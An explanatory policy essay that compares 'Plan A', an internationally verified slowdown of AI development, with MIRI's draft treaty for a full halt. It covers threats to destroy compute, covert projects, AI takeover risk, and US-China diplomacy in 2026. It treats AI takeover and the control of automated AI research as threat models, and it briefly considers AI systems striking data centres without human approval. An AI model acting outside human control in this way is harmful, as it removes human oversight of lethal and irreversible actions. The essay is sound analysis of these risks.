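No such rule helps much once more than two powers can start an intelligence explosion. Suppose Europe catches up and puts some of its data centres where only the United States can reach them and others where only China can. The United States would then have to rely on China to destroy some of Europe's compute, and China might side with Europe. Two of Plan A's principles conflict here, because spreading AI to more countries makes progress harder to reverse. The replies so far mostly concern the United States and China, so this objection still needs an answer.

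### Would a government destroy its own economy's computers?

The name recalls mutually assured destruction, the theory that nuclear powers don't attack each other because they expect retaliation. The comparison is discouraging because nuclear deterrence works when nobody attacks, whereas Plan A depends on governments being willing to attack when a rival breaks the rules. If the United States started an intelligence explosion, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its own and join the race.

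Destruction would also leave China with a smaller share of the world's compute. In the scenario, the United States has less than twice as much compute as China in 2040, but it would have ten times as much if only the reserves survived. A Chinese leader who cared mainly about winning would therefore prefer to race. Forethought concludes that the threat is credible only while both governments still believe a fast intelligence explosion could end in an AI takeover. That belief may not last, because presidents and public opinion change.

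The attacker would have to destroy more than the data centres, because the violator could soon rebuild if its chip factories and robots survived. By then, those factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. The citizen's dividend depends on permits for compute and robots, so a president who ordered the attack would cut off most voters' income. Forethought points out that Nvidia successfully lobbied to remove export controls on its chips, even though those controls threatened far less, only a small part of one company's sales.

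A simple calculation shows how the threat weakens. A government should destroy the compute only if

(chance of catastrophe) × (chance that destruction prevents it) × (loss from catastrophe) > cost of destruction.

Suppose the cost of destruction is 30% of the loss from a catastrophe. The government should then act once it puts the chance of catastrophe above 30% if destruction is certain to work, or above 60% if destruction has only a 50% chance of working. As the slowdown continues, the economy depends more on AI, which raises the cost, and intelligence explosions get faster, which makes destruction less likely to work in time. The threat of destruction would therefore be weakest around 2040, when the overhang is greatest.

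Kokotajlo accepts that destroying compute would cause huge losses and says that it should, because countries would otherwise threaten it over tariffs. He wants it to be a last resort for stopping a country from disempowering the others, with ordinary disputes left to diplomacy. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. That seems plausible when a rival is openly trying to dominate the world, although nobody has tested it.

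The threat is much less believable when the rival appears to have good intentions. Kokotajlo himself sketched such a case. Several years into the agreement, a new American president strongly favors AI. Researchers have made some real progress on alignment, and American companies announce that they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments have doubts, but they think things will probably be fine and aren't willing to wreck the world economy, so they let the United States go ahead.

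Kokotajlo thinks this would still be a big improvement on today, because people would have had years to study the systems and criticise the companies' safety cases. He adds that the risk can't be extremely high if the other governments have chosen not to act. But they might hold back because acting has serious downsides, even if the risk is high too. In the example above, a government would accept a 25% chance of catastrophe. His reply also assumes that governments can judge the risk accurately, though his biggest worry is that they can't.

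Forethought suggests that as the overhang grows, highly reliable AI systems should bomb a violator's data centres without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat believable, but it would arm AIs before developers trust them. The systems could also attack by accident. If the chance of that were 1% per year, there would be almost a 10% chance of destroying much of the economy within a decade, even if everyone kept to the agreement. Automatic destruction would make more sense after the handover to trusted AIs around 2040.

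### False alarms and deliberate collapse

A critic of the AI Futures Project argues that even a government willing to act might not know when to do so. Radar can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other would see it. But an intelligence explosion might be visible only to experts, who would disagree about the same training run. A government could mistake harmless research for a breach, or convince itself that a real breach was harmless.

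Kokotajlo concedes that the evidence could be ambiguous, but he argues that regulators would have far more information than they do now, more time to learn, and rival companies eager to point out one another's risks. He sees no better way to handle this if companies are going to build superintelligence at all, and says that anyone who finds the remaining risk unacceptable should prefer Plan S. This compares the plans fairly, but it doesn't explain how governments would decide within hours.

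The critic also worries that a country might trigger the destruction on purpose. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain a relative advantage by having both sides destroy them. An American president who saw China catching up might be tempted to end the deal, because the reserves would restore America's ten-to-one lead in compute. Or an unstable leader might order the destruction, since the design makes it quick and nearly bloodless.

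Kokotajlo's point about high costs applies to a leader who is annoyed about trade, but not to one who expects the other side to suffer much more. Negotiators could adjust the reserves to make the losses more equal, but they would have to predict how much each economy would depend on AI years later. Reserves that gave China more than its original share would also not fully restore the earlier balance.

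Friedman is only partly right to argue that exposed data centres invite seizure, sabotage and pre-emptive attack because they are valuable hostages and, unlike nuclear submarines, can't survive a first strike. A country that lost its data centres could still withhold its codes and send its troops, so its rival would gain little by striking first. The greater danger is that a government that expected to lose its data centres soon might use them to start an intelligence explosion first.

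If the agreement collapsed and the two sides did not destroy their new chips, the United States would be worse off than China. China would keep its larger share of compute, and American research would already be public. Forethought considers it quite plausible that China would then win the race, which would probably lead to one dictator ruling the world. If both sides destroyed the chips, China would lose most of its gains in compute but keep the algorithms and probably the latest chip technology. Forethought still thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

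### Building fewer chips instead

The most direct way to prevent a compute overhang is to not build the chips. Forethought leans towards a version of the plan that bans new data centres and chip factories at first and lets AI improve slowly through better algorithms, much as Plan A* would. If that agreement collapsed, countries could start building data centres and chip factories again, but this would take time.

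Forethought isn't sure that holding back chips would be safer overall. Its main argument for doing so is that governments will learn more as they go, so they should start with the option that is easier to change. They can build more compute later if they find that safer methods need it. But if they build the chips first and then find that they can't reliably destroy them, they will have to give up something enormously valuable.

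Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative and says he would be very happy with it. He still prefers Plan A, partly because algorithms can't be uninvented. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are riskier than larger versions of familiar ones, since they are more likely to break existing safety methods. His first point weakens Forethought's argument about flexibility, because governments that started with better algorithms could add chips later but could not take the algorithms back from a covert project that had copied them.

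Governments could also let compute grow only as fast as they could show that the destruction arrangements worked. They could easily test part of this with monthly drills, in which China would withhold its codes from a few randomly chosen American sites for an hour and the United States would do the same to Chinese sites. If any chips kept running, both countries would stop adding compute until engineers found out why. The drills would show that the devices worked, but not that a leader would be willing to switch off everything.

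## How do the terms differ from a full halt?

Governments might prefer to stop making AI more capable altogether if they doubted that they could destroy the chips or that AI systems could be trusted with alignment research. The most detailed proposal for such a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a complete draft treaty from MIRI with a commentary on each article. Kokotajlo and Larsen commented on earlier versions but do not necessarily endorse the result.

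The United States and China would lead the agreement and try to bring in every other country. Members would promise not to build superintelligence or do anything that brings it materially closer. Nobody knows how much more progress it would take to build superintelligence, so the draft agreement sets its limits well below the level its authors consider dangerous.

### What the MIRI draft would limit

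The draft limits training runs by FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a run performs. According to the draft, limiting what a model can do would be better, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. The times below assume the chips run at half their top speed and use 8-bit numbers.

| Size of training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
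| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week | Under 2 minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing | Up to 2 years | Up to 3 hours |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with a few exceptions | More than 2 years | More than 3 hours |

The upper limit is about a third of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the frontier in August 2025. By then, 50 to 100 models had exceeded the limit. Companies could keep running these models and selling services based on them, such as existing versions of ChatGPT, but could use no more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further. The best general-purpose AI on sale would therefore probably be a model finished before the agreement began.

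More specialised systems could continue to improve. The treaty's technical body could allow larger runs for things like self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests.

Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) in one place or on one network would have to keep them in a registered facility that inspectors monitor. The treaty text gives countries 120 days to do this, but a schedule in the appendix gives the smallest of these clusters until the second year. The later date seems more realistic, since the authors expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite hard to find. Factories could keep making AI chips under supervision.

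Limits on training would not work for long by themselves, because algorithms keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in under six years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model as capable as those from the largest runs of 2025. After ten years, anyone with 16 H100s could do the same in about a week without asking for approval. If a ban on research made this progress ten times slower, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 57 years to reach that level instead of six.

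The draft therefore also bans or controls research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The same rules cover research into training across unmonitored sites and into designing and making better AI chips. Nobody could publish, teach or fund banned research. Governments would interview people who used to do such research, track where they work, and place auditors in some organisations.

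The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to watch a large share of them. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. The authors accept that a few people developing a new kind of AI on ordinary computers would be hard to detect. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work, as an international centre did in the 1990s to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists from selling their skills.

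### The two agreements compared

| | MIRI's draft halt | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | As soon as governments are willing, and before AI can automate AI research | 2029 in the scenario, when AI is about to automate AI research |
| Compute | Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP prohibited; governments may cap chip production | All training stops at first; chip production may then quadruple each year |
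| Algorithms | Research towards more capable general AI banned or controlled | Research continues; governments ban methods they consider dangerous |
| Publication of research | Publishing banned research is illegal; inspectors see training code in confidence | Developers publish code, methods and results |
| Permitted models | Existing models, small new ones and some specialised systems | Anything below a ceiling that rises to top-expert level, except new advanced open-weight models |
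| Verification | Inspectors monitor every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and interview researchers | Governments trace holdings above about 2,800 H100-equivalents, monitor data centres and rerun samples of their work |
| Length | Unlimited, probably decades | About ten years, or longer if alignment remains unsolved |
| Exit | A year's notice, during which the country gives up or disables its large AI clusters and chipmaking equipment | If the deal breaks down, both sides lose the chips built since signing and fall back on their reserves |
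| Response to a breach | Sanctions first, with sabotage, seizure or military strikes as a last resort | Diplomacy first, with destruction of the new data centres as a last resort |

In its first year, Plan A is stricter about training than the MIRI draft because it stops all new runs, even small ones. After that, Plan A is meant to control how AI improves, while the MIRI draft is meant to keep general-purpose AI from improving at all until it is safe to continue.

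Scher and colleagues don't specify the exact conditions for ending the halt. They suggest waiting until alignment researchers have been solving problems for years and agree on which methods would work for superintelligence. Governments would also need strong protections against misuse and a cautious AI project that the whole world could monitor. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Plan A's ceiling stops rising at a known level of capability, but the plan's final step depends on much the same judgement about alignment.

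A country that left the halt would still not be free to build superintelligence. If the other members had credible evidence that it was trying to, they could attack its AI projects, and they would have agreed in advance not to retaliate against one another for proportionate attacks.

### One training run in 2032

Suppose that in 2032 an American company wants to train a new general-purpose assistant with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest run in 2025. At the speeds in the first table, 100,000 H100s would take about two months.

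The MIRI draft would forbid the run because it is 500 times over the limit. Inspectors wouldn't need to know how capable the assistant would be. The company could ask to train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take its chips under three hours. It would have to show inspectors all its code and data and use only methods on an approved list. It could also improve its best model from before the agreement, but would have to stop at 10²³ FLOP.

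Plan A would probably allow a company to train a model on a hundred thousand chips in 2032. That is 0.002% of the American cap for that year, and two years of controlled scaling would probably have produced stronger models already. The company would publish its methods, inspectors would check the run, and regulators would decide whether the finished model was safe enough to use.

If the company wants the assistant to keep learning after its release, nothing changes under the MIRI draft, because the training run is still far too large. Under Plan A, officials have to judge the learning method itself, and in the scenario they ban a system of this kind. They would have to keep making such judgements for ten years as the systems grew more capable.

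The halt's rules are more complicated for small experiments. Suppose a university group uses eight H100s for a day and finds a way for a medical AI to learn from fewer scans. The run needs no approval, and the draft encourages medical research. But if the same method would make general-purpose models much cheaper to train, the work might count as restricted research. Somebody would have to decide whether it did, and the group might not suspect a problem until after making the discovery. The draft includes a secure way for researchers to report such accidental discoveries.

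A halt still requires judgement, but it makes one kind of mistake less harmful. If officials wrongly ban the medical method, patients wait longer for a better test, whereas if Plan A's officials wrongly approve a dangerous method, companies may use it on billions of chips. Officials enforcing a halt could also make a serious mistake by failing to recognise a major advance in algorithms, but they would have fewer new systems to judge.

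The simple rules also depend on an early start. According to Scher and colleagues, monitoring training is enough only while existing models can't do much to advance AI research. Once they can, a company could stop training and still run thousands of copies of them as researchers, which might find better algorithms and make the limits on training useless. Governments would then also have to control how people use AI, which Scher and colleagues say would be more intrusive and might become impossible.

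They judged in August 2025 that existing models were probably not capable enough to cause this problem. That judgement is weaker now that Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, by the company's own measure. A halt that began in 2029, on Plan A's timetable, would probably need controls on how models are used from the first day. It might have to keep the strongest existing models switched off, or bar them from AI research, as Plan A does for models on public sale.

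### How many chips would remain?

Under a halt, companies would still want chips to serve customers with existing models, and the MIRI draft allows the two governments to limit chip production but doesn't require it. If they let the world's compute grow by 10% a year, it would be 2.6 times as large after ten years. By the rule of thumb behind Forethought's warning, an intelligence explosion would then be about twice as fast as at the start, compared with about 600 times as fast under Plan A in 2040. If the research ban had worked, a country that broke the agreement would also have few new algorithms to use.

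With fewer new chips, the economy would depend on them less, so the threat to destroy them would be more believable. If destroying them did 3% as much harm as a catastrophe, instead of the 30% in the earlier example, a government would have reason to act when the risk of catastrophe was a tenth as high.

But the MIRI draft leaves existing chips in place, and a country with 100,000 of them could exceed the training limit within three hours of breaking the agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this might leave other countries little time to respond. They kept the chips because existing AI is useful and they think inspectors could monitor it. They mention devices that would let each country shut down the other's chips, and data centres in third countries, as optional additions. Governments could therefore combine a halt with Plan A's methods of making the agreement reversible.

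### Who would do the alignment research?

Human researchers would have to do much more of the work during a halt, though they would still have today's AI. In the recent study where AI agents corrected faults in small models, each attempt took about 30 minutes on one chip, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is one five-thousandth of the amount that would need approval under the MIRI draft. Researchers could continue such experiments, but they couldn't study new frontier systems or get help from AIs much better than the ones they already had.

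Scher and colleagues think this trade-off is reasonable because they doubt that the more capable AIs would solve the problem. The first human-level AIs might be unable to solve it quickly. Stronger AIs would have a better chance but would also be more dangerous to build. Scher and colleagues also doubt that developers could align or control such AIs well enough to rely on their work, or be confident that they had done so.

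Plan A is more hopeful, and today's agents provide some evidence for each side, since they are good at improving a safety score but poor at open-ended research. If MIRI is right, most of the extra capability in Plan A adds danger without much benefit, but if Kokotajlo is right, a halt gives up the AIs most likely to finish the safety research.

The MIRI authors grant that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They want governments to prepare for a much longer one because nobody knows how hard alignment is, and leaders can end a long halt early if the work goes well. This plan makes sense if the halt is stable, but if it is likely to collapse, researchers may be better off using the time to study stronger systems.

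### Plan S, and dismantling the chip industry

Plan S, the full shutdown in *AI 2040*, is similar to the MIRI draft. According to second-hand accounts, the United States and China stop new training and algorithmic research, place auditors in each other's projects, and let existing AIs keep running. AI progress slows at least tenfold. The author who wrote this part said in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement that he gave it less detail than the main scenario and deliberately left the ending open.

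In the same discussion, one of the authors called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A". The group recommends Plan A but doesn't consider a long shutdown unreasonable. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recalls Kokotajlo saying that the scenario is meant to be a floor, so people should ask whether a rival proposal leads to an outcome at least as good. The authors think Plan S may meet that standard.

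A participant in the discussion wanted to go further and make the halt hard to reverse. Governments would destroy a large share of existing AI chips, the most advanced chip factories, the lithography machines used in them, and the equipment for building those machines. They would also disperse the engineers so that companies lost their practical knowledge. After that, inspectors would mainly have to make sure nobody built new factories.

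The proposer expects that if this agreement failed, countries would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train frontier AI again, and could use that time to revive the deal. Scher and colleagues independently suggest that rebuilding might take a decade or more. Both figures are rough guesses, and rebuilding could go faster the second time because the designs and many of the engineers would survive. But even five years would be far more warning than the hours or weeks governments might have if Plan A collapsed.

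One of the scenario's authors worried about covert projects. In his example, the economy has recovered by 2040, but talks about restarting AI safely are making no progress. A secret project with 100,000 chips has made its algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient since 2030. The project is a few years from automating AI research and would probably build superintelligence a few years after that.

With those algorithms, the project could match what 1 to 10 million chips could have done in 2030. That is only 1–10% of the compute companies would have used for AI research in a race, but nobody else would have much compute either. The author didn't think it was obvious which plan would be safer, even using the group's own model of such projects.

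The proposer doubted that such frightened governments would cheat, put the chance that spies would find a covert project at over 70%, and expected other countries to bomb it. If the chance of an attempt were 40%, this would leave at most a 12% chance of a project that nobody found. By comparison, one author gave a 20% chance of a covert project that overtakes Plan A or comes close. The 70% is also a guess, and a small research group might be harder for spies to detect than a large data centre.

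Dismantling the industry would be expensive. The proposer first suggested that it would cause a stock market crash at most twice as bad as Plan A's. Another participant objected that delaying enormous economic growth by a century must cost investors more than twice as much as delaying it by ten years, especially since Plan A allows rapid growth in the meantime. The proposer accepted this, but still expected Plan A's initial crash to be 30–50% as large as the one from dismantling the industry, because investors wouldn't know whether governments would ever lift the training halt.

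Whether such a long wait is worth it also depends on what happens in the meantime. The proposer hopes that by 2126 the great powers will be as friendly as France and Germany are today, after a century like Europe's since 1926. Relations improved greatly over that century, but it also included a world war and decades in which Europe was divided between armed camps.

### Enhancing human intelligence

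Some supporters of a long halt want to use the time to make people smarter before anyone builds superintelligence. A commenter on the announcement compared building it now to making an important, irreversible decision while drunk or tired. Smarter people might understand the problem better and solve alignment, or find a safer option that nobody has thought of yet.

The commenter meant raising the population's average intelligence by three standard deviations, or 45 IQ points. About one person in 740 now scores at least 45 points above average, but after such a change half of all people would score that far above today's average. The commenter also argued that if average intelligence were 45 points lower, people might build superintelligence without noticing the danger. A similar increase might therefore let people see dangers and solutions that today's researchers can't.

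Participants in the discussion mostly doubted that brain implants would produce such a large gain. One of them had co-written an article about editing adults' genes and now considers the article far too optimistic. They thought changing or selecting the genes of embryos was more promising. One commenter thought this would very likely add 30 IQ points, and quite likely 45 or more, within one generation. The main uncertainty is whether the effects of many genes keep adding up at such high levels.

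The scenario's author replied that enhancing a whole population would take at least 40 years, and would probably not happen within 60 even if governments banned AI for a century. Most people would have to accept the technology first, and they might wait to see how the first enhanced children turned out. He also doubted that smarter people would be more careful, since many of the people racing to build superintelligence are highly intelligent. That is weak evidence, because AI companies hire people who are very able and eager to build AI, but it does show that intelligence alone doesn't make people cautious.

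A few thousand exceptional researchers might be enough for alignment research, so it wouldn't require enhancing a whole population. One participant expects gene editing of embryos to work within about two decades. If the first of these children were born in 2046 and began research at 25, the halt would have to last until 2071. If the agreement were as fragile as one author expects Plan A to be, it would have about a 4% chance of surviving the 45 years until then. An agreement would have an even chance of lasting that long if its risk of collapse stayed at about 1.5% a year.

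## Would the United States and China agree, and how would they settle disputes?

Plan A and a full halt both depend on two rival governments accepting limits on their own AI and letting foreign inspectors in. In the scenario, China signs because it fears falling further behind, and the American president signs out of fear that nobody will be able to control what American companies are building.

### What each side would gain and lose

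China has a strong motive to agree if the scenario is right about 2029. In that year, the United States has better models and about ten times as much compute as China, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes the argument that this advantage would keep widening the gap. An agreement would let Chinese companies read American research and give them years to catch up. It would also more than double China's share of the world's compute by 2032.

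The American share would fall by more than half over the same period. Friedman considers this the plan's central problem, because the concessions that would attract Beijing are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. Beijing would reject a deal that preserved a decisive American lead, because it would see the deal as a way to hold China back. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in talks with China, wants to keep the lead. In November 2026 he called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

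Whether any terms could satisfy both governments depends partly on how each rates its chances in a race. Suppose a government values winning at 1, and values both losing to its rival and losing control of AI at 0. If it thinks a race would end in an AI takeover with probability *q*, and that it would otherwise win with probability *p*, then racing is worth

(1 − *q*) × *p*.

A government should sign if its share of the benefits of a deal is worth more to it than racing. If both governments agree that the United States has an 80% chance of winning and China 20%, the values they place on racing add up to 1 − *q*, where *q* is the risk of a takeover. A deal worth 1 in total could then make both better off, however small that risk. But if the United States rates its own chance at 80% and China rates its own at 50%, the values add up to 1.3 × (1 − *q*), and no division of the benefits works unless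 both governments put the risk of a takeover above about 23%. If the danger that the deal would collapse made it worth only 0.8, they would have to put the risk of a takeover above about 38%.

China may well be that confident. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months, but notes that China leads in electricity, batteries, industrial robots and many other technologies. It questions whether the American lead will last, whether it would be enough to dominate China, and whether Chinese leaders would foresee that dominance. Kokotajlo replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to want a deal but the United States would have more. That is true, but it may not make a deal more likely, because the calculation above depends on the two sides' combined confidence, which stays the same if one government loses as much as the other gains.

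Chinese leaders might also understand the danger and still refuse. Friedman thinks the scenario assumes that they hold their present views because they lack information, which events will supply. He points out that they could prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in an international system that exposes sensitive research, limits military projects and weakens the Communist Party. Plan A would also ban new advanced open-weight models, ending a policy that currently serves China well. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

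China publicly opposes a slowdown. Its Foreign Ministry said in September 2026 that it saw no reason for a pause (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ*). At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount". However, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that he would restrict systems able to exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Plan A is meant to prevent such systems, among others, so he seems to object more to a general slowdown than to particular bans.

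Some Americans would expect China to sign and then cheat. The AI Futures Project put the chance that a secret Chinese project would stay hidden and move fast enough at under 10%, and concluded that it wouldn't be worth trying. A commenter on its blog argued that China would gain even if the secret project failed, because the agreement would still slow the United States. The commenter is right that slowing the United States could be a goal in itself, but that is a better reason for the United States to refuse the agreement than for China to cheat on it. China would get the same benefit by complying, along with the research and the time to catch up, and a secret project would put all of this at risk.

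Even a willing American president couldn't deliver the agreement alone. Friedman points out that private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls spending, courts hear property claims, and a formal treaty needs the Senate's consent. He thinks the scenario has the United States commanding industry as China does, and China opening itself to auditors as the United States does. Neither government has shown that it could change so much in a few years.

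A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues, so they would have to change their minds about both before this deal made sense to them. The reader thought a frightened government might instead take over the AI companies, perhaps under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry. A takeover could make it easier to negotiate with China, because officials would control what they were promising to limit, but it would undermine the plan's aim of spreading AI among about ten competing companies.

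### The odds, and whether to regulate at home first

According to Friedman, the people who wrote the scenario individually give Plan A a 3–15% chance of happening. If an agreement then had an even chance of lasting ten years, the chance of the full slowdown would be about 1.5–7.5%. These low odds affect what governments should do now, though they don't make the recommendation a bad one. Registering new chips and developing monitoring equipment would be useful under several policies. Waiting for China before passing any domestic rules would probably waste time.

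That supports Kokotajlo's later view that the United States should probably regulate at home first and then invite China to match it. Congress could begin without anyone else's consent, and regulators would get practice before negotiating the details with China.

Slowing down alone would shrink the American lead. If the United States is six months ahead, its rules halve the speed of its research, and China keeps its present pace, China would catch up in a year. If the rules slowed American research by only 10%, catching up would take five years. The United States could therefore adopt mild rules on its own without quickly losing its lead, but not a slowdown as large as Plan A's. An invitation to China would also have to let each country inspect the other, and the talks fail over these inspections in the scenario's versions of Plans B, C and D.

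### Who would decide what to allow

Under Plan A, each country's own regulator supervises its companies, with no world regulator above it. The countries negotiate common limits through a group the scenario calls the Consortium. Its decisions include when to pause and which AI systems companies may release to the public.

The scenario's most detailed example of a dispute leads to the 2031 ban on continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release. A Chinese company gets early results and thinks further investment could produce an AI that learns a job from fairly little data. The company has to publish its research, so companies and nonprofits around the world soon notice and begin arguing about it in public.

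The technique would be extremely valuable, but it would undermine safety cases and help any covert project. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, while American regulators and independent risk assessors want a ban. The dispute reaches the American president, who calls Xi Jinping. The two leaders bargain, threaten and shout at each other. Xi agrees to ban this kind of system if the United States does the same, and the regulators settle the details.

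In the scenario, other disputes would probably follow the same pattern. Governments would ban a training practice everywhere when most of them, weighted by bargaining power, agree it is unsafe.

This example is easy in some ways. The Chinese company had to publish its method, so it could not have kept its advantage for long, and the ban applied equally to American companies. The company had only early results, so few businesses depended on the technique. Xi would find it much harder to agree to a ban if Chinese factories already relied on the technique and American ones did not.

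Weighting countries by power could also put China at a disadvantage. The scenario gives no formula, but suppose each country's weight were its share of compute in 2032, with 35% for the United States, 20% for China and 45% for all other countries combined. To reach a majority, the United States would need just over a third of the other countries' weight, while China would need just over two-thirds. The critic expects China to object to any arrangement in which other countries could outvote it.

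### The missing procedure

Plan A explains in detail how governments would monitor chips and how they could destroy each other's data centres as a last resort. The critic's main objection is that it includes almost nothing about how they would settle a disagreement before that point. The critic suggests that this could lead to regular confrontations like the Cuban Missile Crisis.

Agreements usually narrow what countries have to bargain over. The critic cites the World Trade Organization, whose dispute procedure is meant to produce different results from those that power alone would dictate. Without a similar procedure, a leader in Beijing or Washington would have to accept a definite danger, that a rival could cripple their country's economy, in return for protection from a vaguer one, and this could stop governments from signing.

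The scenario also doesn't explain why the Consortium would decide wisely. The Consortium generally makes the choices the authors recommend, such as pausing at the right level. The critic thinks the missing procedure reflects a real conflict, because neither power would accept a rule that favoured the other. The United States and China can deadlock if only they vote, but letting other countries break the tie would require both powers to give up control to them.

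Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to impose and thought their choice was best, but would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed one that worked. He also argued that public research, combined with the threat to destroy compute, would be a significant improvement on today even if governments had to improvise case by case.

He may be right about how the agreement would work once it existed, since governments today often have to argue about AI systems they can't examine. But that doesn't answer the objection that the United States and China might not sign. Negotiators could reduce this problem without creating a world regulator by agreeing on what happens while a dispute continues. If a company may carry on until both governments object, its own government has a reason to delay. Letting either government stop the work for 60 days would cost the company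 money but give experts time to study the method. Each government could have a limited number of stops per year, so that neither could use them to harass the other's companies.

Other countries would also want a say in these rules. Friedman points out that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests, and bargaining power from their place in the chip supply chain. Canada and Mongolia would have to agree to host data centres that are meant to be easy to destroy.

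He would start with much narrower agreements, such as crisis hotlines, shared tests for a few catastrophic capabilities, and human control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States might relax some export controls in return for Chinese cooperation. The agreements would include limited inspections, outside help with disputes, and notice periods for withdrawal. This approach is more likely to get started, but it could be too slow. If AI automates AI research around 2029, governments would have only about three years to move from hotlines to inspecting each other's data centres.

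### What governments and companies did in 2026

The steps that governments and companies took in 2026 were closer to Friedman's first stage than to Plan A.

| Step | What it involves | How it falls short of a verified slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | About 1,000 employees of AI companies ask for governments to have the power to slow AI | A request, which gives no government that power |
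| White House accord, September | Six American companies promise internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary, and doesn't cover Chinese companies |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, September | Officials discuss risks and warn each other of serious incidents | No limit on AI development and no inspections |
| Understanding on military AI, November | People must be involved in decisions about major military operations | Limits how armed forces use AI, not how fast it improves |
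| Anthropic's delays, November | A later training run, and a short wait before a new model helps build its successors | One company's promise, lasting only weeks |

The accord was the Trump administration's main agreement with the companies. The Associated Press reported in September that it also requires a board committee at each company, and that President Donald Trump would name someone to oversee it. None of this would let a foreign government check what an American company was training.

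Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May, but *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that they signed nothing. They made more progress in September, when both governments issued statements promising an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House statement calls the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement calls it AI.

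An incident channel could be useful well before a slowdown. If an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese computers, a quick warning might stop Beijing from mistaking the accident for an attack. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements leave out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese research institute on AI strategy, said at the Hong Kong forum that the two sides still needed to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. Plan A would require them to settle much harder questions, such as whether a failed check was cheating or a software error.

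The governments had promised another exchange by the end of November. According to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN, Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led the first round, and the governments set the next for 27 November. It is unclear whether that meeting took place. In December, Free Press Journal, drawing on the South China Morning Post, reported that the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism was unclear, and that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on AI at the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen.

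Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. Xi called for both countries to always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent then announced an understanding that humans would keep control of military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Inspectors would struggle to check such a promise, because a data centre's records don't show how carefully an officer considered a machine's advice.

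Trump's position has shifted, though it is hard to tell how far. In September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). He has also opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle AI. But on 20 November he announced that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he didn't say what the guardrails would cover or when negotiations would begin.

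At the same press briefing, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. That would rule out the American data centres in Mongolia that Plan A relies on to make its threat of destruction believable. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department had also restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. Washington could later offer to relax such controls in return for inspections, but both governments are still trying to win the AI race.

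### What the companies offered

In his September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, which it could do by itself.

In a second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed something closer to a limit on AI research automation. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he urged Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train future ones. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier. Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, quotes Amodei's explanation that even this wait prevents the fastest version of the loop, in which a new model immediately starts improving the next. The wait also gives researchers a little time to study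 the model first.

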